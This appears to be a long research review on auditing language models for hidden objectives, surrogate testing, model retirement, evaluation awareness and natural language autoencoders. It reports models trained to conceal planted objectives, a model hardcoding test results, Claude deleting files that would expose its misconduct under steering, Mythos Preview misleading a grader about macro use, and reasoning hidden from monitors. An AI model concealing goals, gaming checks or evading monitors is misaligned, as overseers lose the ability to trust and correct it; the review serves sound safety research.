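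Most of the gap in the sentence test disappears when the comparison is limited to questions with the same correct answer. Any two competent models tend to have high log-odds on questions where "true" is correct and low log-odds on the rest. This alone produces a high r², even if the models disagree about which questions in each group are clearest. The sentence test compares each prompt with the same prompt minus one sentence, so the difference between the groups cancels out.

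When both models are right, they agree much more on reasons than on answers. This reversal is partly due to the selection, because keeping only the cases both models get right narrows the range of log-odds, which tends to lower r² for answers. A surrogate that matches well on answers may still match poorly on reasons. Random variation in the APIs does not explain the imperfect match, because repeated runs of the same model agreed closely enough that noise alone would have allowed an r² of at least 0.913 for every pair.

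Models from the same developer can differ in this way too. On a harder reasoning test, the r² between GPT-4o's and GPT-4.1's answers was about 0.84. But when Chlenski and colleagues changed the system prompt, the r² between the shifts in the two models' answers was below 0.1.

### Why similar attention patterns predicted so little

The team could also examine the internals of five of the open-weight models. Their attention patterns, averaged over each model's layers, were very similar, with a median r² of 0.904 between models. But one model's attention to a sentence barely predicted how removing that sentence would affect another model's answer (0.002).

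Part of the reason is that attention is never negative, whereas removing a sentence can shift the answer in either direction. When Chlenski and colleagues ignored the direction of the effect, the figure rose to 0.199, which is still low. Attention shows how much information one position takes from another, without showing how that information affects the answer.

The mathematics of the final layer makes the distinction clear. If z is the final activation, and v is the direction that separates "true" from "false", then

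Δℓ = Δz · v = ‖Δz‖ ‖v‖ cos θ,

where Δz is the change in z from removing the sentence and θ is the angle between Δz and v. Suppose that v = (1, 0, 0). A change of (0, 3, 4) has length 5 but no effect on the answer, while a change of (1, 0, 0) is much shorter and alters the log-odds by 1. The open-weight models agreed well on the length of the change (0.843) but poorly on its alignment with v (0.201). Much of the agreement on length merely reflected whether the sentence belonged to the instructions, the passage or the question.

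Internal similarity can therefore be misleading evidence for a surrogate, and a simple test through the API can be more informative. Chlenski and colleagues tested how often the best open-weight surrogate for GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5 14B, identified the passage sentence that most influenced GPT-4o's answer. In the third of prompts where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's own answer, Qwen did so 82% of the time, compared with 29% for chance and 63% for choosing by word overlap. On the other prompts, Qwen did so only 47% of the time. An outsider can use Qwen alone to find the prompts where it is likely to work well, but Qwen's confidence in its answer does not help find them.

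The study did not test steering or SAE features, so it cannot show whether the persona features in Llama and Qwen resemble those in GPT-4o. Outsiders can still use its method to reject a poor surrogate before they rely on it. For Claude, they would have to estimate the probabilities by repeated sampling. Repeating the sentence test with 100 samples for each full and shortened prompt would take about three million requests, and would still miss small changes in how likely Claude is to give an answer that it gives almost every time.

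### When the model changes or disappears

A closed model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. Chlenski and colleagues ran the sentence test on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite five times and got the same results each time, but these had a correlation of 0.925 with results from about two months earlier. For GPT-4o, repeated runs had a correlation of 0.953 with one another and 0.891 with the earlier run. Google and OpenAI had probably changed something in the meantime.

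Outsiders can no longer run such tests once a developer withdraws the model. By early December 2026, the developers had withdrawn most of the models in the main interpretability studies from their general APIs.

| Model | Internal finding | End of general API service |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Features such as the Golden Gate Bridge | 21 July 2025 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Paths for addition and rhyme | 19 February 2026 |
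| Claude Opus 4 | Detection of injected concepts | 15 June 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Detection of injected concepts | 5 August 2026 |
| GPT-4 | Dictionary of 16 million features | Last versions scheduled for 23 October 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Reportable concepts | 30 November 2026 |
| GPT-4o | Toxic persona feature | Last versions scheduled for 14 January 2027 |

OpenAI's *Deprecations* shows that some GPT-4 versions had already shut down on 26 March 2026. The versions scheduled to shut down in October no longer appear on OpenAI's later list of upcoming shutdowns. The two remaining GPT-4o versions were still available in early December.

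Outsiders had less than eleven months after publication to test Anthropic's addition claim on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and less than five months to test the J-lens study's predictions on Sonnet 4.5. Users of Anthropic's API can no longer run the proposed introspection experiment on Opus 4.1, even the parts that don't require access to activations. These limits don't apply on Amazon Bedrock or the Google-managed version of Google Cloud's service, which set their own retirement schedules for Claude models. After OpenAI shuts down a model, it may still sell some developers dedicated access.

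The most useful experiment for outsiders to run on GPT-4o is to fine-tune it as Betley and colleagues did, but this will become impossible before the model is retired. OpenAI stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from new customers in May 2026 and will stop accepting them from existing customers on 6 January 2027. For another eight days after that, outsiders will be able to query the GPT-4o models they have already fine-tuned, but not create new ones to test a prediction about the toxic persona.

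Anthropic acknowledges that retiring a model cuts off researchers who are studying it. It has committed to preserving the weights long term and hopes to make past models publicly available again, but has set no date.

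## Auditing a model with a planted objective, with and without internal access

When an auditor finds no hidden objective in a commercial model, the model may have none, or the auditor may have missed one. Researchers can remove this doubt by training an objective they choose into a model, which they call a model organism, and asking people who don't know the objective to investigate. They can then count the misses as well as the successes, and compare auditors with different kinds of access.

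The researchers who plant the objective in an auditing game know what the model has learned to do, but not which features or circuits produce the behaviour. The game therefore tests whether a method leads people to the right conclusion about a model, but not whether any particular feature label or attribution graph is correct.

### The 2025 game

In March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known exercise of this kind, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a version of Claude the objective of pleasing reward models. A reward model is a network that scores answers during training in place of a human judge, so a language model can learn bad behavior from its errors. The team made up 52 such errors. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, one was scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate,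 whether or not it suits the dish.

The team first trained Claude on synthetic documents that described all 52 errors. They then fine-tuned it on answers that exploited 47 of them, and used reinforcement learning to strengthen the habit and penalise Claude for admitting it. Afterwards Claude also exploited the other five errors, which it had only read about, and new ones that the researchers described in a prompt. This is evidence that Claude had learned a general objective, since 47 separate habits would not have carried over to new cases.

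Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Two readers' summaries of the paper, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* and *Methodology and findings on detecting hidden misalignment in AI models*, give the same account of what each team could use.

| Team | Weights | Training data | SAEs | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
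| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | No, API only | No | No | No |

Marks told VentureBeat that human teams spend a few days on such an audit. According to the second summary, one researcher found the objective in 90 minutes, but the summary is unsigned, so this figure may be unreliable.

Team 3's success shows that auditors with the weights and the data could find the planted objective without an SAE. Team 4's failure is harder to interpret, because the team lacked the weights, the data and the SAEs. To measure the value of internal access alone, Anthropic would have needed one team with the weights but no data, and another with the data but only API access. A single team is also a very small sample, since auditors vary in skill.

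The training data in this game were unusually informative. An auditor who noticed chocolate in an unlikely recipe could search the data for the word and find a document explaining why reward models supposedly like it. A commercial model's training data are unlikely to describe its hidden objective. Still, Team 4 was in much the same position as any user of a closed model.

Its failure does not prove that text alone was insufficient. Anthropic had trained the assistant to keep the secret, but not the other characters the model can write. When researchers made the model write the user's next message, Marks said, "sometimes its simulated user will just totally spill the beans". This happened in 1.2% of samples, as Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, recount. When the model instead continued a third-person description of an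 assistant behaving strangely, the rate was 11.4%. At that rate, 20 attempts have a

1 − (1 − 0.114)²⁰ ≈ 91%

chance of producing at least one revealing text, though an auditor would still have to recognise its importance.

### What SAEs added to searching and questioning

Teams using an SAE found features related to the hidden objective that were active even on innocuous questions. Such features could lead an auditor to the objective even if the model's output never revealed it. But Anthropic had also trained the SAE on the synthetic documents, which may have made these features easier to find than in an ordinary audit.

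Human auditors can play a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described AI agents that can replay it from the same starting point any number of times. A single agent found the planted objective in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions, and often got stuck on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%.

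Interpretability tools and semantic search, which finds training documents by meaning, were both key to the agents' successes. SAEs therefore seem to have helped the agents even when they could search the data, although Team 3 had succeeded without SAEs. Anthropic cautions that it developed and tested the agents on the same game. The agents also lost track of long investigations in ways people would not, so a tool may help human auditors more or less than it helps agents.

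### A public copy on Llama 3.3 70B

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the auditing game on the original model, but in December 2025 Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released an open-weight replication. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on the same synthetic documents, but replaced the later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation (training on pairs of better and worse answers).

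Llama also learned to exploit errors held out from this later training. After a final round of training against confession, it almost never revealed its objective, even when the questioner already knew it or supplied the opening words of its reply. Having Llama write the user's message or continue a third-person text also produced almost no revelations in 100 attempts each. The difference from Claude is clear only for the third-person method. Claude's rate for user messages was 1.2%, and at that rate 100 attempts would produce no revelation about 30% of the time.

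The team then examined the model's internals with an SAE that Goodfire had trained on ordinary Llama. They summed each feature's activation at the token that marks the assistant's turn and examined the top 20 features. One of these, feature 30277, was active where Llama exploited an error, for example by adding a country's population in brackets, using needless decimal places or recommending a film. It was also active on the synthetic documents about those errors.

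An auditor might still have overlooked the feature. In the original Llama it responds mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry, so an ordinary label would not have included reward models. The researchers already knew the objective when they examined the feature, and they did not run an auditing game. They write that they are unsure whether finding the feature would have led a team to the planted objective.

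A follow-up, *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, reports 43 features in the Llama version that distinguish between replies that hide the objective and replies that admit it. The difference appeared again in a separately released dataset, but only when the analysis left out the user's messages. Some of the features reflected wording that Llama used before the training, so a detector built on them might respond partly to writing style.

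### Which tools helped in AuditBench

A test on one model with one planted objective cannot show which auditing tools work in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version flatters every user, another favours Russia's geopolitical interests, and another praises the work of Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally.

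The team planted each behaviour using either example conversations that demonstrate it or fictional documents that describe it. They then discouraged confession, either by fine-tuning the model on discreet answers or by a stronger method that also penalised confessions. Before this step, models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and models trained on conversations confessed on about 9%. The stronger method reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%, according to the team's March 2026 summary.

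The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target model and set the target's system prompt, and in most conditions it had one other tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The team ran every combination of target and tool 16 times.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Needs activations | Success rate |
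|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, user messages or prefilled replies, with the agent writing each prompt | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilled replies, with prompts from a second model | No | 51.6% |
| User messages, with prompts from a second model | No | 53.2% |
| Raw text completion, with prompts from a second model | No | 58.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools did not use the model's internals. Their advantage came from a second model that wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time, ran them and returned the results. Without this help, the agent used the same techniques poorly, and it never tried raw text completion in two-thirds of the runs where it was available.

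Some of the "black-box" methods here need more access than an ordinary API provides. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues describe the basic chat condition, which had a 35.5% success rate, as similar to what most APIs offer. Raw text completion requires an interface that accepts text without chat formatting, and the other two methods require control over whose turn the model writes or how its reply begins. A developer could give outside auditors these options without exposing weights or activations, and in AuditBench they were more useful than the internal tools.

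The internal tools were SAEs, the logit lens, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. The tools' usefulness depended on how the team had trained the target model.

| How the behaviour was planted | Training against confession | Average change in success with internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 points |
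| Conversations | Milder | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

Among the white-box tools, activation oracles and steering towards confession did best, while SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model. On the hardest models, where the team had planted the behaviour with conversations and used the stronger training against confession, no white-box or black-box tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

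Despite these averages, SAEs clearly helped with some models. One model trained on documents was subtly biased against the regulation of AI. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs. With a list of SAE features, many of them about governance and regulation, it succeeded in 8. But it succeeded in 14 with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two black-box tools. No internal tool helped with the model that praised Anthropic researchers. When the agent had that model write many user messages, they included messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent used this clue to find the answer in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

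The agent did not always guess correctly, even when it had good evidence. One model cheats on programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Steering models towards honesty hurt the agent's investigations, because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have and the agent pursued them.

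The comparison is also somewhat unfair to internal methods. The SAE, logit-lens and oracle tools returned fixed results from 50 generic prompts, whereas the best black-box tools let the agent suggest what to try next. An agent that began to suspect a bias about regulation could not check which features were active on a question about regulation. AuditBench is therefore good evidence against these particular tools when a small model uses them, but weaker evidence about what a skilled person with full access could find.

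### Are planted objectives too easy to find?

Planting an objective usually means fine-tuning a finished model on a large amount of text about one subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that this leaves a mark even on unrelated text. They ran models before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 random passages and computed the average difference at each of the first five tokens:

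δ = average of (h_after − h_before).

When a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice was steered along δ and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks instead.

An agent based on GPT-5 received such steered replies, along with words decoded from δ, and could send the models five prompts. It identified the general subject of the training for 91% of 33 planted models. The best agent with only chat access managed 39%, even with up to 50 prompts. Internal access was decisive in this study, which seems to conflict with AuditBench. The results probably differ because Minder and colleagues used model diffing, while AuditBench's internal tools examined only the finished model. Neither study compared diffing with AuditBench's best black-box tools.

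Minder and colleagues think the mark is a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns cakes, a model can predict the examples better by representing cakes all the time. Broad fine-tuning of the kind that turns a base model into an assistant left little or no mark. Success on narrowly trained models may therefore be little evidence that auditors could find an objective that arises during ordinary training. AuditBench acknowledges that its own models may be unrealistically easy to audit for the same reason.

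One remedy is to mix unrelated text into the training data. In three small models, Minder and colleagues found that adding as much unrelated text as relevant text kept their agents from finding the planted facts. But the mixing also weakened some models' belief in those facts, so the improvement in realism may be partly due to a weaker planted behaviour.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this. They planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in models with about a billion parameters, and adjusted the training so that nearly all models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Mixing in unrelated text then had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made the quirk harder to find in two, easier in two, and made little difference in the other four.

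How the team planted the quirk mattered much more. In the most realistic version, they altered part of the model's original preference training data instead of adding a training stage at the end. Quirks planted this way were usually among the hardest to find with the internal tools, which included the J-lens. Quirks were also hard to find in models that had learned them by imitating another model's answers. Activation oracles identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in these models, compared with 41.1% in the models trained directly. SAEs gave so little valid signal that the team left them out of the main results.

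These results support the objection, but they do not strengthen the case for black-box auditing, because an AI investigator that saw only ordinary outputs found almost nothing in most of the models. The internal tools generally worked best when they could compare a model with an earlier version, which an auditor of a closed model would have to get from its developer.

Planted objectives can be harder to find than natural ones in another respect. The 2025 game and AuditBench used models trained specifically not to confess, and a fault that arises by accident may come with no such training. Anthropic's agents have also found behaviour in Claude Opus 4 that nobody planted. This partly answers the objection, because it shows that the methods can find natural behaviour, but without a known answer nobody can tell how much the agents missed.

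Marks hopes that a developer will one day be able to cite a failed search by expert auditors as some assurance that a model has no hidden goals. How much assurance depends on the rate at which such searches succeed. Suppose that a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden objective, and that an audit would find one 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls to

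(0.10 × 0.42) / (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) ≈ 4.5%.

For AuditBench's hardest type of model, the average detection rate across tools is 22%. At that rate, if a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden objective, an audit that finds nothing lowers that chance only to about 8%. The drop is even smaller if natural objectives are harder to find than planted ones.

A game in which every model has a planted objective cannot measure false alarms, so audits also need to be tested on harmless models. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's own audit process on three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. A person working with an AI agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. The saboteurs had no training in concealment, so this was an easier test than the 2025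 game. Two harmless models are also too few to estimate the false-alarm rate well, since an audit that wrongly flagged a third of harmless models would still clear both 44% of the time.

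## Internal evidence in pre-release safety assessments of Claude

The developer of a new commercial model has no planted answer to check an audit against. It must also allow for evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is probably being tested. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than in real use.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on safety tests than earlier Claude models, but it also often wrote that a scenario looked like a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), which reported the model's tests and risks on release, used evidence from inside the model to examine how far its detection of tests explained the better results. This was the first Anthropic system card to use mechanistic interpretability.

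### Suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic first used model diffing to compare an early checkpoint with the final model. It did this with an SAE trained on the middle layer of a checkpoint from the later stages of training. The researchers ranked features by how much their average activation had risen on each set of test prompts. A feature for fake or suspicious content rose most on "synthetic honeypots", which are invented scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior. Features for fictional content, machine-generated text, and writing about rationalism and AI safety also ranked in the top ten on at least one misalignment test. Activations barely changed on ordinary documents.

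For the honeypots, the researchers took measurements only on the prompts, so Claude's remarks about tests cannot explain the rise. However, Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on very similar scenarios, which may have taught it to recognise them. Features for harmful AI characters and for jailbreaks about misaligned AIs became less active. This is roughly the reverse of what OpenAI saw after training GPT-4o on bad advice, and suggests some of the improvement was genuine.

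Anthropic also exaggerated the difference between the outputs of two models. If s is the score a model gives a possible next token, the exaggerated score is

s_new + α (s_new − s_old).

With α = 1, a token that scores 2 in the old model and 3 in the new one gets a score of 4. When the researchers exaggerated the difference between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, the model said more often that the honeypots were tests, and often said so earlier in its reply.

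To see whether awareness affected behaviour, the researchers suppressed 14 directions, one at a time, by steering away from them at every token. Ten were SAE features, including the four above. The remaining four were differences in activations between paired prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Highest rate with a direction suppressed | Sonnet 4, unsteered |
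|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0 | 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0 | A few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 | – |

As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random SAE features on the honeypots, using vectors of the same length as for the chosen features. This reduced mentions of testing less than suppressing the chosen features did, and it caused no misaligned actions, so the misbehaviour was not just the result of disturbing the model. The control is less suitable for the four directions from paired prompts, because the researchers did not standardise their lengths. The control also does not establish that a direction represents only evaluation awareness. Anthropic acknowledges that a direction might combine awareness with something about ethical behaviour, but thinks this unlikely because neither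 the paired prompts nor the text that activates the features concerns ethics.

The effects were also small and uneven. Steering with most directions led to misaligned actions on at most five of the 100 honeypots, and some directions led to none. In one scenario, Claude could delete files that would reveal its own misconduct. Without steering, it refused and did not mention a test, but it deleted the files when a "testing" direction was suppressed. This suggests that unstated awareness of being tested contributed to the refusal. However, the steered model also left out the reasoning that usually accompanies such actions, so the steering may simply have made it reason less well.

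In longer tests, where another AI model played out a scenario with Claude over many turns, suppressing the "fake or suspicious content" feature increased several kinds of bad behaviour more than suppressing random features did. In one scenario, for example, Claude managed a mine and kept production at its maximum after learning that the runoff was poisoning villagers. In most such cases, Claude went along with harmful instructions or leading situations rather than pursuing its own goals. Anthropic therefore suspects that recognising a test mainly reminds Claude of its principles.

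The researchers examined 1,000 unsteered replies from the early checkpoint to find out what these features do in normal operation. Among replies that did not mention a test, activation of the four features predicted misaligned behaviour better than chance, but only weakly. The features therefore seem to explain a small part of the variation in behaviour.

Even with evaluation awareness suppressed, the final version of Sonnet 4.5 did not behave worse than Sonnet 4, so Anthropic concluded that this awareness accounted for only part of the improvement. The blog post *Claude Sonnet 4.5* also argues for this conclusion, because the model improved in situations that could just as easily occur in real use. But suppression removes only the awareness represented by the chosen directions. If the model also represented its suspicion in other ways, the full effect of evaluation awareness could be larger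 than Anthropic measured.

The internal evidence affected how much Anthropic could trust its alignment tests. Anthropic based the formal safety level for the release on tests of dangerous capabilities, not on this evidence. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic decided not to report full results from one set of misalignment scenarios because the model so often recognised them as tests.

### How natural language autoencoders work

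The Sonnet 4.5 experiments depended on researchers choosing suitable directions. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, described a tool that needs no such choice. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two modules, both built from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser V receives an activation h and writes a description z, usually a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor R reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average squared error,

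‖h − R(z)‖², where z is a description that V writes for h.

The three-number example from the first section shows why this rewards informative descriptions. Suppose h = (2, 7, 3). If the description is "French text about a bridge" and the reconstructor outputs (2, 6, 3), the squared error is 1. If the description is only "French text" and the reconstructor outputs (2, 4, 0), the error is 3² + 3² = 18. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error, so it learns to mention the bridge. The reconstructor learns directly from pairs of descriptions and activations.

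This objective doesn't require readable text, and in early experiments some verbalisers degenerated into gibberish that the reconstructor could still use. The researchers therefore first trained both modules on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of what a language model might be thinking about at the end of a passage. They also used a penalty to help keep the descriptions readable. To check for hidden codes, they paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their parts or translated them into French. These changes made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. The finished NLAs reproduced 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

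A description can lead to a good reconstruction even if some of its statements are false. The verbaliser is a language model whose output can include guesses, and a wrong guess about a related subject may still help the reconstructor.

### Checking the descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present several cases from the audit and from later experiments, and check each with another method.

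| Behaviour | What the descriptions suggested | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language | Claude had decided early on that this was the user's real first language | Anthropic found training examples with translated prompts and untranslated answers |
| Claude reported the right answer to a sum, 491, after a rigged tool had returned 492 | Claude had worked out 491 before using the tool | An attribution graph contained features for numbers ending in 91 |
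| Claude gave an even number when asked for an odd one, after a system prompt that rewarded even numbers | Claude knew that even numbers earned a reward | Steering based on an edited description produced more odd numbers |

The language case is the most convincing because the descriptions led the researchers to suspect a specific fault in the training data, which they then found. Anyone with access to the data could confirm the fault without trusting the NLA.

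In the number case, the researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the description, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and steered Claude along the difference. This worked better than steering with random vectors, and since the edit did not mention odd numbers, it probably changed what Claude represented about the reward. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and sampling settings, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public API. Outsiders therefore could not check even the behaviour, which can be observed without access to activations.

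Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to look for evaluation awareness that Opus 4.6 did not express. They described the activations at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if another model judged that any description showed awareness. Two of 50 real coding sessions (4%) counted as aware, and both were about designing evaluations. The rate exceeded 5% on ten of sixteen evaluations, and on seven of those Claude never mentioned a test. A blackmail scenario was the only evaluation where Claude mentioned a test in more than 5% of transcripts.

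Nobody can observe what Claude believed, so the researchers changed things that should affect its belief. Steering towards evaluation awareness raised the NLA measure on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because steering adds to the activations the concept that the verbaliser may then describe. In a better test, the researchers left the activations alone and made the prompts more realistic. For example, they turned a chemistry exam question into a message from someone who had just run an experiment. Across eleven evaluations, the measure fell or stayed the same, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

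### The audit benchmark and known errors

The researchers then tested NLAs on the Claude 3.5 Haiku model from the 2025 auditing game, which had a planted objective. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting errors in reward models. In earlier work, agents had succeeded with an SAE trained on the documents that planted the objective, but failed with one trained on other text. This time, Anthropic trained both the SAE and the NLA only on general text.

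Agents with an NLA could find the planted objective without access to the model's training data. SAEs did not reliably help. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read NLA descriptions that linked this to a known reward-model bias. The NLA was a copy of the model with the planted objective, and it probably benefited from what that model had learned about the biases in training. This advantage is realistic, because a developer could make the same kind of copy of its own commercial model.

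The choice of layer is a more serious problem for applying the result to real audits. Anthropic put the NLA just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias. The output of NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model did not mention reward models, though it did mention individual biases. An auditor looking for an unknown objective would not know which layer to choose. NLAs also did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found, and gave no benefit when agents could search only the pre-training data, which contained the incriminating documents. The benchmark supports the narrower claim that NLAs can help an auditor connect odd behaviours to a common cause.

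NLAs also make false statements about the text the model is reading, and further training did not noticeably reduce the rate. For example, when Claude read about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Statements about general themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and statements that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. On average, removing a true statement from a description harmed reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was not consistent enough to identify individual errors.

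Researchers could measure these errors because they had the text, but they could not check statements about what Claude was thinking in the same way, and those statements matter most in a safety assessment. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using NLAs to suggest explanations and testing those explanations with other methods.

Anthropic released its training code and finished NLAs for several open-weight models, and Neuronpedia hosts an interactive version. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *Natural Language Autoencoders* (instagraham, 2026) listed the models as Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, and Llama 3.3 70B. Outsiders can use these NLAs to measure how often the method invents details, or to repeat the realism test. The error rates may not carry over to Claude, partly because about half the activations used in reinforcement learning for the open-model NLAs came from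 chats, while those for the Claude NLAs came mostly from ordinary documents. Chalnev independently developed a similar method, which makes it less likely that the basic idea works only for Anthropic.

### Evaluation awareness in open-weight models

Outsiders can test several of Anthropic's claims about evaluation awareness on other models. One is that a direction in a model's activations can influence whether it says it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) supports this for Olmo 3 and Qwen3 models. Steering them towards an evaluation direction made them mention testing more, though the effect varied considerably between models. In base models, the layers where steering worked best were scattered. After fine-tuning on example answers, steering worked best in fewer layers, and these remained stable through later training. This is compatible with Anthropic's finding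 that later training strengthened such representations in Sonnet 4.5, but the paper measures where steering works, not how active the representations are.

Without steering, most of these models hardly ever mentioned being tested, so they are poor subjects for repeating Anthropic's main experiment, which suppressed awareness that was already there. The finding that steering can make a model talk about tests does not show that suppressing awareness makes it misbehave. Testing that claim requires an open-weight model that often recognises tests and behaves well in them, with steering in random directions as a control.

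Other work raises doubts about what the directions represent. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), steering OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20b with features related to sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) increased evaluation awareness about as much as steering with features related to scheming. Fine-tuning models to be more sycophantic also made them appear better at detecting signs of a test. A direction can therefore change evaluation awareness without specifically representing it. The result gives some support to Anthropic's view that evaluation awareness need not involve strategic deception, since a model might notice tests because it pays attention to what people expect.

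A model may also be able to notice steering. *Steering Awareness* (2025) fine-tuned seven open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to detect it. The best model detected 95.5% of injections of concepts it had not seen in training, with no false alarms. Claude Opus 4.1 detected only about 20% in Lindsey's introspection test, and Sonnet 4.5's system card does not describe any training for this task, so the problem may have been minor for Sonnet 4.5. A future model that noticed steering might treat it as another sign of a test. However, the fine-tuned models were no better at resisting steering, and in one test they were easier to steer.

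*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses an open-weight model that outputs a marker when it is aware of being evaluated but would not otherwise say so. Telling the model in the system prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker. Telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because deployed models can also be tested. Steering vectors worked less well than either kind of direct statement about evaluation.

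Outsiders could test Anthropic's claim that recognising tests improves Claude's behaviour, even without access to the model's activations. They could give a current Claude model the same scenarios with and without a statement that the scenarios are not evaluations, and compare its behaviour. If Claude misbehaved more with the statement, this would support the claim. If nothing changed, Claude might simply not have believed the statement.

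### From Claude Mythos Preview to Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic continued to use internal evidence in 2026. During the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, NLAs revealed apparent reasoning about how to mislead a grader, none of which appeared in the model's written output. The model had been told not to use macros, but it used one and added a variable indicating that it had not. *Evaluation Awareness*, a third party's summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, internal analysis found the model privately considering that it might be in a test.

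Anthropic reported that interpretability analyses of Claude Mythos 5 indicated the model represented some of its reckless or destructive actions as transgressive while carrying them out. In Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found that internal representations could largely distinguish evaluations from real use, but that this awareness had so far affected behaviour only modestly. The J-lens results on Sonnet 4.5's blackmail test likewise suggest that evaluation awareness has a real but limited effect.

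Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, made internal evidence more important. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the model's system card shows it is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Monitors that read this reasoning may therefore miss more of what the model does. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic said this made the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

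The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before its release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model can consider this possibility without believing it, so the figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 believed it was being tested in nearly every case. The figure is also not comparable with the 29% for Mythos Preview, which came from a different set of tests. Still, if a model considers the possibility in nearly every case, testers have very few cases that show how it behaves when it doesn't. In the technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems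 are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

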